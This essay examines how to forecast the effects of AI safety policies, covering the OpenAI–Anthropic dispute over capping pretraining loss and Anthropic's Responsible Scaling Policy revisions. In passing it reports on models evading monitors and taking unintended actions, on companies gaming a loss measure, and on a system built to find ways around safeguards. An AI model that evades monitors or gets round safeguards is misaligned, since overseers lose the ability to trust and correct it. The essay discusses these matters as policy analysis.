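Suppose a company has finished the sepsis experiment and wants a forecast before it runs the news experiment. It asks Priya, an invented forecaster. She knows from trial runs that news scores vary about two-thirds as much as sepsis scores, so she multiplies each sepsis gain by two-thirds. She then halves the result, because the task is new and the best sepsis results were probably partly luck. Each gain she forecasts is therefore a third of the sepsis gain.

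Priya gives a dated copy of her forecasts to someone outside the team, along with the scoring rule and the rule for excluding runs. The exclusions matter because a program can look safer by recommending fewer articles. The researchers dropped runs that returned 35 or fewer. The table shows the real results in percentage points.

| Change | Priya's forecast (80% range) | Result | Priya's squared error | Squared error of predicting no effect |
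|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 4 (−3 to 11) | 4.3 | 0.1 | 18.5 |
| Safety lead | 9 (1 to 17) | 1.5 | 56.3 | 2.3 |
| Safety document | 5 (−2 to 12) | 5.3 | 0.1 | 28.1 |
| Lead and document | 11 (3 to 19) | 8.5 | 6.3 | 72.3 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 30.3 |

Priya's forecasts have 48% less error than the benchmark (1 − 15.7/30.3), and all four results fall inside her ranges. Nine-tenths of her error comes from her forecast for the safety lead. If the company could make only one change and followed her forecasts, it would choose the safety lead over the chat or the document and get the smallest gain of the three.

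Someone who expected the sepsis gains to carry over unchanged would have had an average squared error of 332, eleven times the error from predicting no effect. A company that relies on its own trial of one task can therefore be badly wrong about the next.

Anyone can invent a good forecast once the results are out, so Priya's score is not evidence of how well a real forecaster would do. Her four questions are also not separate tests, because all four gains are measured against the same ordinary teams. An unusual set of those teams would shift every result.

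### Capping how well models predict text

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how much harder it is to forecast the effects of a policy that no company can randomize. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. "Loss" is the same measure on a different scale.

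In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A forecaster would have to make assumptions about all three before estimating the policy's effects.

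In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

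| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the other two drawbacks. Companies could easily change their training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. A cap on pretraining could also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. That supports the concern but does not show that the same gain in capability from pretraining would have been safer.

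Kaplan's figures come from a time without a cap. They show that loss is a poor guide to capability, but not how companies would respond to a limit. To forecast that, suppose that pretraining would add 8 points to the best model's capability score next year and reinforcement learning would add 12. A cap removes 6 of the points from pretraining. Companies move staff and chips to reinforcement learning and gain 4 extra points there. The cap's effect is then

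−6 + 4 = −2 points,

a third of what someone would forecast if she ignored the companies' response.

The cap could still increase risk. If each point from reinforcement learning brings r times as much risk as a point from pretraining, the change in risk is proportional to

−6 + 4r.

The cap reduces risk if r is below 1.5 and increases it if r is higher. So the two sides need to estimate how much of the lost progress companies would recover and how much riskier the recovered progress would be.

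The table turns their arguments into forecasts of the cap's effect. The dates and sizes are only examples.

| Argument | Effect forecast |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: limits would keep safeguards ahead of capability | At the end of 2027, monitors catch at least 10 points more of the misbehaviour that testers plant in the best models |
| OpenAI: shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind | A company that delays a model loses fewer capability points relative to its rivals |
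| Kaplan: companies would game the measure | Models with the same reported loss score at least 5 points higher on capability |
| Kaplan: companies would turn to reinforcement learning | Its share of training compute rises by at least 10 points |
| Kaplan: this would make models less safe | The best models take more unintended actions per 1,000 tasks |

Comparing the years before and after a cap would not show whether these forecasts were right, because training methods are changing anyway. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws relied on pretraining while companies were turning to other methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but has improved greatly since. A cap would therefore probably slow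 progress more now than Kaplan's older examples suggest.

Small experiments could test parts of the argument. A company could give 40 research teams the same computing power, ask each to train the most capable small model it can, and impose a loss limit on 20 randomly chosen teams. The difference in capability between the two groups' models would show how much progress the limited teams recovered. To estimate r, researchers could bring small models to the same capability by the two routes and compare how often they misbehave. Forecasters would still have to judge whether large companies would act like the limited teams.

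The two companies' positions are also closer than they appear from the dispute. Pachocki's limits would use loss along with other measurements, and Kaplan would also test what models can do after all their training, whether they can evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A forecast of the effects of capping loss alone would be about a policy that neither of them wants.

### What Anthropic expected from its own policy

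Anthropic has published more than one retrospective on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which began in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic expected governments to recognise the risks as AI advanced and work together on them, according to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

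In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) said some of the strategy had worked as intended, but AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

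It is useful for a company to admit this, but nobody can score the original expectations, because a claim like "Governments will recognise the risks" has no date or probability. People also disagree about what the company had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay about the change, says that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, although many people thought it had bound itself. Readers then argued about whether an earlier pledge to delay development "if needed" applied when rivals carried on. Two forecasters who read that pledge differently would predict very different effects from the same policy.

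The policy's text also changes quickly. Anthropic lists five versions between February and July 2026, so a one-year forecast of the policy's effect must specify which version it covers. Version 3.1 reworded the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company decided it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had observed. A forecast by the company can therefore now trigger part of its safety policy.

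Anthropic publishes some predictions with dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027, and reports that it finished in October 2026. The forecast's Brier score is 0.16 if "moderate" meant 60%, and 0.04 if it meant 80%. This was an event forecast about finishing a project. To make an effect forecast, Anthropic would have to predict how many fewer weaknesses outsiders will find because of the new system. It could test that prediction by fixing a random half of the weaknesses the system finds and then inviting outsiders to attack.

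Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has a similar gap. It reports that cyberdefenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. The benefit depends on how many of those flaws they would have found without Claude, and how many would have been found first by attackers.

### When a company forecasts its own policy

People who run a programme tend to overestimate its results. An AI company has further reason to be optimistic because customers, regulators and investors read its predictions. It also chooses which outcome to measure, holds the data and can change the policy halfway through. Anthropic, for example, set its own goal for finding weaknesses, ran the comparison and announced that it had succeeded.

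A company may also exaggerate the harm from a rule that a competitor proposes. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and a cap on loss could slow one more than the other. This is a reason to give less weight to their predictions, but not to dismiss their figures, which outsiders can examine.

Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that precise triggers for action reduce a company's flexibility and its bargaining power with regulators. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies file dated plans for what they would do in specified situations, and perhaps lose a deposit if they fail to act. These plans would be forecasts of the company's own actions, and each filing could also state how much the company expects those actions to reduce harm.

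Outside forecasters can already make some predictions about company policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies a possible benefit, that other companies will copy Anthropic's new risk reports, and a risk, that they will use its changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anyone can count how many companies do each, but it is harder to tell how many did so because of Anthropic, since rivals face the same pressures and new laws.

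To forecast effects on safety, outsiders would need to see more than companies usually publish:

- the dated text of the policy, and every exception the company has made to it
- the number of incidents before the policy, the number of tasks they came from, and how hard the company looked for them
- every trial of the policy, including those the company abandoned
- for a cap on loss, each model's loss on the same secret set of texts, because companies now measure it on their own data, and the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning

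The company would also need to put numbers on its written judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes some dangers in its headings as "unlikely" and others as "somewhat unlikely", and a forecaster cannot tell how much the two probabilities differ.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows for both redactions and external review. Kaplan supports placing outside auditors inside companies, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists evaluators with "employee-like access" among the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such an evaluator could give 15 to 30 forecasters the baseline figures under a confidentiality agreement and keep their forecasts sealed until the trial ended. The company would then have to publish only the forecasts, the measured effect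 and the scores.
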